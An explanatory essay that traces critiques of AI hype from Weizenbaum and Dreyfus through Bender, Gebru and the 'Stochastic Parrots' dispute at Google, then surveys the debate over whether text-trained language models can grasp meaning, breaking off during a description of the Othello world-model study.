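# Critiques of hype and celebrity in AI research, and the replies to them

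## What do critics of AI hype object to?

AI hype means claims about what artificial intelligence does or will do that go beyond the evidence. Complaints about it go back almost to the founding of the field in the 1950s. The present round began around 2020, when a group of researchers argued that companies, and some of their own colleagues, were overstating what large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could do. Many of the critics object to what the hype helps fund as much as to its inaccuracy. They point to the money and computing power that a few firms now hold, and to the writing and labour those firms used to build their products. Companies and other academics have replied to these criticisms, and the critics also disagree among themselves, sometimes sharply.

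### How a language model works

A language model of the kind behind chatbots is a program trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then performs a long series of multiplications and additions on these numbers. The adjustable numbers in that calculation are called parameters, and a large language model has billions or more. The result is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model gives nearly all the probability to "Paris".

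A language model's parameters start out random. Developers then run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each position, the training program looks up the token that came next and computes an error, −log p, where p is the probability the model had given to that token. The error is about 0.7 if p was 0.5, and about 4.6 if p was 0.01. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Several critics start from the fact that this procedure makes no reference to truth or meaning. But chatbot developers add further rounds of training, which shift the parameters towards answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. "It only predicts the next word" therefore describes the first stage of training better than it describes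 the finished product.

Engineers call each later use of the model "inference". The software picks one token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes. The parameters stay fixed throughout.

Developers have mostly improved these models by scaling, which means increasing their parameters, training data and computation. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that predict how a model's average prediction error falls as the model and its data grow. These formulas don't establish that every other ability improves as that error falls, and people disagree about whether it does.

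Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. MMLU, for years one of the most cited, consists of multiple-choice questions with four options each, on subjects from law to physics. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly, and random guessing gets about 25% right. The questions should not appear in the model's training data, but this is hard to guarantee when that data includes much of the web. When they do appear, researchers call it contamination.

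### Two meanings of "hype"

*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) defines AI hype as any performance claim, capability narrative or system description that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Theoretical support means a statistical or mathematical proof. Empirical support means a well-designed, reproducible study whose result holds outside the original experiment and is worded to match what the researchers measured.

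Thais uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test, as her example. If a researcher reports that a model scored 88 percent on MMLU, anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. "The model understands language" is a much larger claim, because a model can get the right answers in other ways. The questions may have been in its training data, or the right options may differ from the wrong ones in some recognizable way. Thais cites work by Niven and Kao, who found in 2019 that BERT, an early language model from Google, owed its score on a test of argument comprehension to statistical cues in the test set. The test lacked construct validity, meaning that it did not measure the ability its designers said it measured. To support the claim that a model understands language, a researcher would have to remove such cues, try tests of quite different design, and define "understands".

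Thais also notes that 2023 models did far worse than people on some other reasoning tests. Those scores can't be used to judge current models, but even without them, a high score on one test doesn't prove a general ability.

By this definition, a claim can be hype when someone makes it and still turn out to be true. The same standard applies to confident statements about what machines will never do, and critics of AI have made several.

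Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who formerly worked on Google's Ethical AI team, use the word "hype" differently in *The AI Con* (2025). For them, hype means exaggerating a product or technique to sell it, by telling the audience that they must buy or invest early or miss out. An overclaim in a journal article with nothing for sale counts as hype for Thais, but perhaps not for Bender and Hanna. Their central case is a corporate manager who hears that competitors will win unless the firm adopts AI now. A test score can't settle whether that manager is the target of a sales technique.

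### The critics before 2018

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a program that could hold a typed conversation. Keywords in the user's sentence triggered rules for taking the sentence apart (Weizenbaum, 1966, *ELIZA*). Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes his paper's example of a rule that turned "I am blah" into "How long have you been blah", whatever "blah" was. His best-known script imitated the kind of psychotherapist who turns patients' statements into questions, because in that kind of conversation it hardly matters if one party knows nothing about the world.

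Weizenbaum was alarmed by how people responded to ELIZA. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) collects his accounts of them. His secretary had watched him write the program and knew what it was, yet after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. Psychiatrists in the area urged him to develop it for treatment, and he later said that most of them were "instant converts". He concluded that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". This is thin evidence, because he did not count how many users reacted this way. Berry and Ciston also found that the famous published dialogue between ELIZA and a "young lady" survives in several differing versions, and they think he probably drew on more than one conversation to make it. People's readiness to credit a computer with understanding because of the words it produces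 is still called the Eliza effect.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the researchers rather than the users. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reviewed the progress toward these goals. The chess program that Simon had written with two colleagues had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. A geometry program had won praise for a "new" proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, but the proof dated from about 300 AD.

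That audit holds up well, but Dreyfus also compared the field to alchemy, whose practitioners had one early success with quicksilver and then spent centuries failing to make gold. He judged the everyday use of natural language "totally intractable" for digital computers. Today's language models run on digital computers and converse fluently, and AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. A defender can fairly reply that Dreyfus was criticizing programs built from explicit rules, and that language models learn from examples, much as he thought people did. Still, his verdict was about digital computers in general. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, identified the weak step in Dreyfus's argument in a reply now on the website Daily Papert as *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He objected that failing to imagine how an algorithm could do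 something is no reason to believe that none can.

Britain's Science Research Council, faced with a growing number of grant applications, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. His survey opens the symposium known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He wrote that no part of the field had made discoveries that "produced the major impact that was then promised". He mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion, the runaway growth in the number of possibilities a program must examine. If every position in a game allows 30 moves, looking six moves ahead means considering 729 million sequences.

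In 1972, respected scientists also wrote to Lighthill that an all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s. He rightly suggested checking such forecasts against earlier ones, though he was wrong to say that machine reading of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach". John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", pointed out in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and referred to no specific papers in his survey. Britain's academic establishment, including funders, still lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

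In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976), himself an AI researcher, made a narrower complaint that has held up better. A programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be proved. McDermott advised renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it implements some part of understanding. Unlike the alchemy comparison, this is a test that a program could pass.

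Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, objects to misleading benchmark names. Researchers gave tests names such as "Reading Comprehension" and "General Language Understanding", and after programs beat the human scores on them, headlines announced that computers were getting better than people at reading. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, make much the same argument about verbs. They write that a chatbot does not "make up" facts, and that such language risks hiding the limits of a probabilistic system.

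By the mid-1980s money had returned to AI, largely for expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists, but veterans of the field were nervous. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 conference panel where speakers discussed a fear that expectations had risen too high and would end in disaster. In March 1985 Melanie Mitchell, who wrote the 2021 paper and was then at the start of her career, published a piece in the magazine *Popular Computing*. She accepted the field's goals but expected slow progress, and warned that real advances might look insignificant beside what the press and salespeople had already proclaimed. The money did dry up, in what researchers call an AI winter. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

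### Where the present critics differ

Deep learning, the training of many-layered networks of parameters on large datasets, revived AI funding after about 2010. Critics of this latest boom make two kinds of claim. Some say that statements about AI are false or unsupported. Others say that AI and the excitement about it give some people too much power over others. Better test results can refute the first kind of claim but do very little to answer the second.

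The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, argue that some AI works and some does not. They treat text-generating models as a real if unreliable advance, and are most sceptical of software that is supposed to predict what will happen to an individual, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Of the critics' claims, theirs is the easiest to check, because researchers can compare each product's predictions with what happened. Thais describes such an audit of a tool that the health-software company Epic sold to warn hospitals of sepsis. The outside auditors found that it missed most cases and raised many false alarms.

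The psychologist Gary Marcus also argues about accuracy, but he criticizes a whole method. He holds that networks that learn statistical patterns will stay unreliable unless engineers combine them with explicit symbols and rules. Mitchell borrows one of his examples. After DeepMind's researchers called the board game Go one of "the most challenging of domains", Marcus argued that charades, which any family can play, is much harder for a machine because it requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. This argument is harder to settle than one about a sepsis tool, because each new success or failure changes the evidence only slightly and developers keep changing the method.

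Bender and Hanna object first to the term "AI", which they call a marketing term. They would rather say "automation" and then ask what someone is automating: decisions about bail or loans, the sorting of photographs, recommendations, transcription and translation, or the production of text and images. They consider some of this automation useful, including spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need scrutiny.

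Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, begins with the history of the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy and three co-authors coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. They needed a name that would cover a mixed set of problems, appeal to a funder and set their work apart from a rival field, cybernetics. The label now covers programs that calculate protein shapes, match faces and play chess. She argues that this shared name creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly, when these are "all separate systems", each built for its purpose. Her description suits face matchers and protein programs well, but large language models less so, since people use the same model to translate, write software and summarise legal documents. Bender counts all of that as one function, the generation of synthetic text, so the disagreement depends on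 how one divides up tasks.

*The AI Con* adds an accusation about power to the complaint that the label is misleading. It accuses a few well-placed firms of selling the illusion in order to take value from other people's work and data, though Bender and Hanna allow that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing. Proving the label misleading would not prove this accusation, which has to be judged on evidence about money, contracts and working conditions.

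Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and co-author of the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", is mainly concerned with harm and with who has the power to inflict it. In her best-known earlier work, she and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial face-analysis products had gender and racial bias. Thais credits the study with pushing the companies to make their systems safer. Bender and Hanna describe how a similar kind of error harmed Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested in front of his daughters in January 2020, after a face-recognition search wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to film of a thief. Better software would have spared Williams, but it would not answer the objection to police searching 49 million photographs, and a system that never made a mistake would make that kind of surveillance more effective.

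Of the critics' claims, the one about power over what gets studied has the least to do with any particular machine. Thais argues that benchmark results, investment and inflated claims reinforce one another and keep researchers focused on ever larger models. Test scores can't confirm or refute this. The relevant evidence is who receives the investment, who can afford the computers, and which other lines of research go unfunded.

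## What did the "Stochastic Parrots" paper argue, and why did it cause a rupture at Google?

The best-known complaint about what gets studied is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (March 2021), in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. Most of the 14-page paper is about the drawbacks of ever larger models and what researchers could have been doing instead. It introduces the now-famous phrase in its title in a single sentence. Two of its four authors jointly led Google's Ethical AI team when they drafted it, but neither worked at Google by the time of the conference where it was presented.

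### The costs of size

Bender and colleagues start with a table of recent models. BERT, an early Google model, had 340 million parameters and learned from 16 gigabytes of text. The newest, Google's Switch-C, had 1.57 trillion parameters and learned from 745 gigabytes, about 4,600 times the parameters and 47 times the text. They expected the growth to continue for as long as larger models scored better.

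"Stochastic Parrots" first considers the energy that large language models use. It takes its carbon estimates from earlier work and adds a question about fairness. The people who gain most from a large English model are those who can afford the devices it runs on and speak the kind of English it handles well. Meanwhile, climate change threatens the Maldives, and floods had just affected 800,000 people in Sudan, yet nobody was building models of that size for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The paper asks researchers to report the energy they use and to treat efficiency as a result worth publishing. It also accepts that if a company will use a model heavily, one that takes a lot of energy to train but little to run may be the better choice.

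The second problem is the training data. Text from the web overrepresents some people's views, and a dataset can grow too large to document afterwards, which the authors call documentation debt. "Stochastic Parrots" recommends that developers budget for documentation first and collect only as much text as they can afford to document. This is the closest the paper comes to directly answering the question in its title, "Can Language Models Be Too Big?"

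"Stochastic Parrots" also questioned how researchers were spending their time. About a quarter of the papers that Bender and colleagues sampled from three leading language technology conferences since 2018 cited the language model BERT, and many researchers were measuring how such models did on tests of language understanding. Bender and colleagues thought these scores meant little, because models could exploit accidental cues like those Niven and Kao had found, and because (as Bender had argued with Alexander Koller) a system trained only on the form of language has no access to its meaning. They asked whether the field had been "led down the garden path". Successors to those models have since proved open conjectures, so the research clearly produced something of value, though no one can say what the same effort would have produced elsewhere.

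### What the parrot sentence is for

People in conversation guess at what the other person knows and wants. They do the same when they read a text by someone they have never met, so they also imagine an author behind text that a program generated. But Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means governed by chance.

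The sentence explains that fluent text is risky because readers assume someone will answer for it, when there may be no such person. In a footnote, the authors write that steering a model towards a certain style or topic isn't the same as intending to communicate. One way to tell the difference, they write, is to ask whether the system, or the organization running it, is accountable for the truth of the output. Part of the problem is therefore institutional, since a company could accept responsibility for its chatbot's statements without changing the model.

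Most of the harms that follow depend on a reader taking the text at face value. Extremists could fill a recruitment forum with invented supporters, and two other researchers had already prompted GPT-3, a large model from OpenAI, to write as a conspiracy theorist. Text that repeats stereotypes can hurt the people it describes, and it may later end up in another model's training data. In the most concrete case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". This shows the harm a fluent mistranslation can do, but it is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the post was one short phrase and the arrest, in 2017, came before every model in the table.

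"Stochastic Parrots" also warns that large models can memorize personal details from their training data, which someone who knows how to prompt them can extract. Unlike the other harms it lists, this one doesn't depend on how people read a model's output. Bender and colleagues cite a study that found larger models more vulnerable to this than smaller ones.

Much of the paper therefore doesn't depend on the parrot sentence being true. Even if language models were shown to understand what they write, they would use just as much electricity, and nobody would know any more about what was in their training data. But the complaint about misdirected research would lose most of its force, and the warning about readers who see meaning where there is none would lose some.

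The recommendations in "Stochastic Parrots" mostly follow from the problems it describes. The paper recommends that researchers consider energy use and financial cost before starting a project, and choose data for the task instead of taking whatever is easy to collect. It also recommends holding a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes, and consulting the people a system will affect, including those who will never use it.

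"Stochastic Parrots" acknowledges a difficulty for its position, because better language models had improved speech recognition, which can provide captions for deaf people. It responds that the largest models were generally too slow for live captioning, and that if they did prove essential, developers might keep them for that purpose and watermark the text they generate.

Bender and colleagues wanted the field to move away from ever larger models, but they didn't ask for a ban. They closed by asking the field to weigh the risks "while pursuing this research direction". They used their strongest language about software that imitates people, which they called "a bright line in ethical AI development" twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

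### The dispute at Google

The draft had more authors than the published paper. In her lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credits three contributors missing from the byline: Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. This fits a Fortune (2020) report that Gebru wrote the paper with four other Google scientists. The fourth was Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead (not the Melanie Mitchell who wrote about benchmark names). She is listed on the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", with the affiliation "The Aether".

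According to Gebru's account, reported by Vice, Google approved the paper internally and the authors submitted it to the conference. Google then objected and told her to either retract the paper or remove her name and those of the other Google employees. She said she would remove her name if Google met certain conditions, including openness about how it had reviewed the paper. Otherwise, she said, they could agree on a date for her to leave.

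She also emailed an internal mailing list for women and their allies, accusing Google of paying lip service to diversity. She wrote, "Stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference", which Platformer used as the subtitle of *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

On 2 December 2020, while Gebru was on vacation, Megan Kacholia, a vice president of Google Research, emailed her that Google was accepting her resignation. According to Fortune (2020), Gebru said that managers had called her message to the list "inconsistent with the duties of a manager" and ended her employment immediately. In Twitter posts collected in Heavy's *A Top Google AI Researcher Says She Was Fired Because of Email*, she wrote, "No one told me that I was fired," but she was sure that she had been.

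Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's side in an email to staff. Data Center Dynamics reported that he wrote that the paper had arrived with a day's notice, when the rules required two weeks, and had "ignored too much relevant research". He also said that Gebru had demanded to know the identity of everyone who had given feedback on it, which he would not provide. MIT Technology Review (2020) quotes him as saying the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication".

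Gebru and Dean agree that she set conditions and said she might leave. They disagree about whether her offer to negotiate a last day counted as a resignation. Google set the date itself and cited her message to colleagues as its reason for acting quickly, so "fired" is more accurate than "resigned".

It is harder to say why Google wanted the paper withdrawn. Language models already helped to run its search engine, which gave it a motive to suppress criticism of them, but that doesn't prove it acted on that motive. Dean's explanation also has a weakness, because reviewers who find gaps in a literature review normally ask the authors to fill them. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote at the time that the company had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of their literature reviews.

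Colleagues protested within days. An open letter accused the company of "research censorship" and "a retaliatory firing", according to ITPro's *Fired female Google AI scientist claims she was 'constantly dehumanized'*, and well over a thousand people signed it. Alex Hanna, then a member of Gebru's team, told the press it was strange to hear from a vice president that her boss had resigned "when your boss hasn't resigned". On 9 December Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologized to staff for the doubts the episode had raised about their place at the company.

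Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. News reports said she had been using a script to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. If those reports are right, the conduct Google cited probably stemmed from the earlier dispute.

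The conference still published the paper in March. Bender's list of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, includes an April 2022 Bloomberg story headlined "Google Paper Cites Research at Center of Its Staff Firestorm".

### The first academic objections

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language, had read an early draft. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (January 2021), he endorsed most of the final version and urged people to read it. He objected mainly to the question in the title, because people who hear that the danger lies in size may conclude that small models are safe, when those can also waste energy, learn from bad data and repeat slurs. He added that the number of parameters is a poor guide to energy use, since Switch-C, the largest model in the paper's table, was more efficient to compute than some of the others.

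The point about energy is good, and nothing in the paper really answers it. But Goldberg was wrong to write that "not a single criticism or concern in the paper is actually about model size", because the passage on leaked personal details is explicitly about the number of parameters. One reader replied beneath his note that size also makes models harder to study, since researchers need several costly processors just to run the largest ones.

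When Gebru said that "size" included the size of the dataset, Goldberg answered that the paper shows only that more data isn't enough, not that more data is bad. Documentation debt is a partial reply, because a dataset is too big once its makers can't afford to find out what is in it. But a bigger budget raises that limit, and the limit gives no reason to avoid a huge dataset that someone has documented well.

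Goldberg's other objection was political. He thought "Stochastic Parrots" assumed, without arguing for it, that a model should reflect the world as the authors would like it to be, and ignored the case for a model that reflects language as people use it. A filter trained on text without slurs can't catch them, and a scholar studying an old society through its writings wants a model that keeps their prejudices.

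The paper is less open to this charge than Goldberg suggests. It criticizes developers for throwing out every web page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, because this also removes pages written by and for LGBTQ people, so it is hardly arguing for models that have never seen such words. It also calls building shifting social definitions into software "necessarily political". A day after posting his note, Goldberg added that one could read the section on harms as advice to careful users, and that people who read it that way probably agreed with him already. His examples still expose a gap, since the paper never separates the uses in which a model should mirror its data from those in which mirroring does damage.

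Michael Lissack, a philosopher of science, was much harsher. He worked from a draft that circulated in late December and, in *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), called it advocacy presented as research. He listed 12 assumptions that he thought the paper concealed, including that nothing can ever offset an environmental cost and that some experts are fit to choose everyone's training data. He also complained that it counted harms and ignored benefits.

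Some of this criticism doesn't match the published text. The paper accepts a larger environmental impact from training in return for a smaller one in later use, so it does not hold that this impact "must always be minimized", as Lissack claimed. He found nothing in the draft about making models more efficient, and Dean made a similar complaint, but the final version covers compressed models and the campaign for energy-efficient AI. It also has more than 150 references, while Lissack counted 128, so revisions may have fixed some of what he and Dean disliked.

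Lissack's criticism was stronger on the subject of benefits. "Stochastic Parrots" recommends weighing benefits against risks, but apart from the discussion of captions it says little about what large models might be good for. It also doesn't explain who should decide when communities disagree about what belongs in a dataset. Lissack weakened his case by likening this one-sidedness to the fraud of Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who made up his data, because any reader can reply to a one-sided argument, whereas invented data deceives even careful readers.

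### What became of the phrase

In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender answers this kind of joke seriously in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*. She says that people do pick up phrases from one another, but reuse them because they find them meaningful and have something to communicate. The term spread well beyond computer science, and the American Dialect Society made it a candidate for the AI-related word of 2023.

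Many people now use "stochastic parrot" to dismiss AI in general. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects that the term described models that had only learned to predict text, and that today's products are nothing like them. The 2021 paper does define a language model as a system trained on "string prediction tasks", and that training is only the first stage for a current chatbot. Anyone who applies the phrase to current chatbots needs a further argument that the later training makes no difference to meaning.

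In a Medium post in May 2026 and an interview with *IEEE Spectrum* in June, Bender said that the phrase was a description of language models that generate text, not a hypothesis about everything sold as AI, and that she hadn't meant it as an insult. She also said the paper's main omission was labour, both that of the badly treated workers who prepare data and that of the writers and artists whose work companies used for training. She is right about the gap. "Stochastic Parrots" discusses at length whose views the web contains, but not whether the people who wrote its text agreed to this use or were paid.

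Her former co-author Margaret Mitchell makes a similar correction about scope. In *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026), Mitchell writes that the phrase was meant to name a logical error, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that a fluent program must be intelligent. Exposing this error doesn't show that the program lacks intelligence, and settling that question requires other evidence.

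Even sympathetic readers disagree about what the phrase "stochastic parrot" commits them to. In *🎯🦜* (October 2026), the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio went through the passage line by line and took the phrase to mean, roughly, a system that produces fluent text with no informed intention and no accountability. He had most trouble with the claim that generated text isn't grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because companies now use human ratings to fit a chatbot's answers to an imagined reader. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering* (2026), Ray and Guest want critics to stop using the metaphor as a put-down. They argue that critics can use it precisely to specify what people give up when they hand over mental work, and who is worse off as a result.

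Even if the phrase is a description, it can be tested for accuracy. "Stochastic Parrots" (2021) states in the same passage that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", and researchers can look inside a trained network to see whether it contains one.

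## Can a system trained only on text understand language?

When "Stochastic Parrots" described language models as working without reference to meaning, it relied on an earlier argument. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, had set out why no amount of text could teach a system what the text means. (NLU stands for natural language understanding, and Koller is a computational linguist at Saarland University.)

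They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. Let E be the set of expressions in a language and I the set of communicative intents, which are the things people use language to convey or get done. Meaning is then the set M ⊆ E × I of pairs (e, i) where people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the intent of getting somebody to open a particular window. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

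A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, which stays the same wherever people use it. Listeners start from that meaning and work out the rest from the situation. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to infer that this means putting a hand inside the coat.

The argument is that understanding requires M, which consists of pairs of expressions and intents. A language model's training data contain a vast number of expressions but no intents, so the model cannot learn from the data how the two go together. The same argument applies to C, because even a conventional meaning has to be something one could check against the world.

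The argument applies only to systems trained purely to predict text. Bender and Koller exempt systems that also learn from photographs matched to text, or from examples in which people have labelled how two passages relate. Today's chatbots are trained on images and go through later rounds of training, so they fall at least partly outside the argument.

### The octopus test

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it learns to predict how B will reply to A, and then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

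Small talk goes well because such messages are mostly social and only need to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. O has never encountered a coconut or a rope and couldn't pick either out among other objects. It has noticed that these words appear in similar contexts to "mango" and "nail", so it sends B's usual reply to messages about those: "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself.

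Finally, a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O can't give a useful answer, and the bear eats A before she discovers the deception.

The story makes a claim about what O knows and a prediction about what it will do. Bender and Koller wrote that O's use of language "will eventually diverge" from that of someone who can connect words to the world. They tried the bear question on GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give usable advice. That doesn't strictly refute the argument, since they have learned from more than text, but most of what they have learned about bears and sticks surely comes from text. An octopus that had read much of the web would be far better placed to answer than one that had overheard two people chatting.

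Bender and Koller had considered this objection and answered that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people constantly think of new things to say and O would have to memorize infinitely many replies. This is the weakest step in the paper, because they assume that a system without access to meaning can only memorize. Such a system might learn something general from text that lets it handle messages it has never seen.

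### Meaning as a role among concepts

Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, and Felix Hill, then at DeepMind, reject the definition of meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), they ask what makes something a postage stamp. A country could make its stamps from clear glass, or sell stamps larger than a house for very large parcels. People can recognize such stamps without having thought through every case in advance, because a stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. On this view, the meaning of "stamp" lies in its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery. Text preserves traces of those relations because people who had the concepts wrote it, so the relations could be inferred from text, much as someone can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements.

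Some evidence suggests that models do recover such relations. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of models that had processed only text, whose internal representations of colour words had a geometry that matched human colour perception. In another study, researchers gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a grid written as text. The model extended them correctly to other directions, even after the researchers rotated the grid, but not after they scrambled the mapping.

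Piantadosi and Hill somewhat misdescribe Bender and Koller's position. They object that "justice" doesn't refer to an object, but Bender and Koller link words to intents, which can concern bank accounts or imaginary worlds. Piantadosi and Hill argue more convincingly that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that relations among concepts are not enough for meaning. Bender and Koller reply that an account based only on those relations leaves out what language is for. Both sides accept that the octopus couldn't find a coconut. They disagree about whether the knowledge it does have should be called meaning, and I doubt any experiment could settle that.

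Another reply is that words must refer to things, but a speaker needs no contact with those things. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that many philosophers, following Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, think people refer to things through their linguistic community. Someone who has never seen tungsten can still talk about it because other people can identify it. A model may inherit reference from its training text in the same way. But Kripke's account also requires a speaker to intend to use a name as the person they learned it from did, and whether a language model intends anything is part of the dispute.

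### How much text reveals about truth

Other researchers have tested the premise that text contains too little information about meaning. Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub and then asked to run a program. They conceded that this code includes unit tests, in which programmers state what result a piece of code should give. They said a system that could recognize these as tests would already have more than form to learn from.

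Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a perfect learner could get from such statements. (Goldberg also criticized the title of "Stochastic Parrots".) Their learner can check any number of times whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. If every expression keeps the same value wherever it appears, a finite number of checks is enough. The learner lists all possible strings in a fixed order and compares an expression with each until it finds a match. "2+2" and "4" match the same string first, so they get the same label.

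This can fail when values depend on context. The paper's counterexample is a family of programs that check whether a number n is smaller than M, where M may be any whole number or infinity. The learner can try ten, a thousand and a million for n and find that each is smaller than M. No finite number of such answers can show whether M is infinite or just larger than anything tried so far. The authors expected natural language to be harder than code, if anything, but did not claim to have proved it. Their standard is also very demanding, since a person with the same finite set of answers couldn't identify M either.

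A year later, Merrill and two other colleagues published a more encouraging result. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, studied entailment: sentence x entails sentence y if y is true in every situation where x is true. "John has three cats" entails "John has at least two cats". Suppose that people choose at random among the sentences they believe. Then x entails y exactly when

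p(xy) = p(xx),

where p(xy) is the probability of a text that starts with x and continues with y. Someone who has just said x believes x. If x entails y, they believe y too and are as likely to say it next as to repeat themselves. If it doesn't, some people who say x will not believe y and so will never say it, which makes p(xy) smaller.

Real people don't talk like this, so the paper also proves a version for speakers who try to be informative without wasting words. The test then becomes

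p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where $ marks the end of the text. The ratios correct for the fact that some sentences take more effort to say than others.

Estimating these probabilities by counting sentences is impractical because it would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, for four-word sentences and about ten million times as many for ten-word sentences. But a language model also assigns probabilities to sentences that were not in its training data. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) applied a similar test to real models, and the test detected entailment well above chance on many datasets. However, it worked in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts, perhaps because people repeat and explain themselves more than the theory allows. Text therefore does carry information about which sentences follow from which,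 although the explanation of how it does so needs revision, and this information would still not help the octopus find a coconut.

Bender and Koller's side has a theorem too. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, divide a listener's uncertainty about what a speaker means into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

Here M is the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context. (These letters don't stand for Bender and Koller's relations.) The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning for someone who has only the utterance. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain even with the context, and the second is the uncertainty that the context would remove. Cheng and Cotterell prove that this total limits how often any system can recover the meaning from the utterance alone, whatever its training.

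They tested the limit on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often leave out pronouns, and the task was to identify the one the speaker meant. The theoretical ceiling on accuracy was about 93%. A simple rule got 85% by using the pronoun if it was there and guessing "I" otherwise. Six models of up to 14 billion parameters did little better.

The mathematics is sound, but it shows less about language models than the paper's title suggests. The same limit would apply to a person who saw only a single subtitle. Cheng and Cotterell also count the earlier conversation as part of the context, although a chatbot receives that conversation as text.

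### A board inside a network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used the board game Othello to test whether training on sequences alone can produce a model of the world. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times, so a player has to keep track of the current colours to know which moves are legal.

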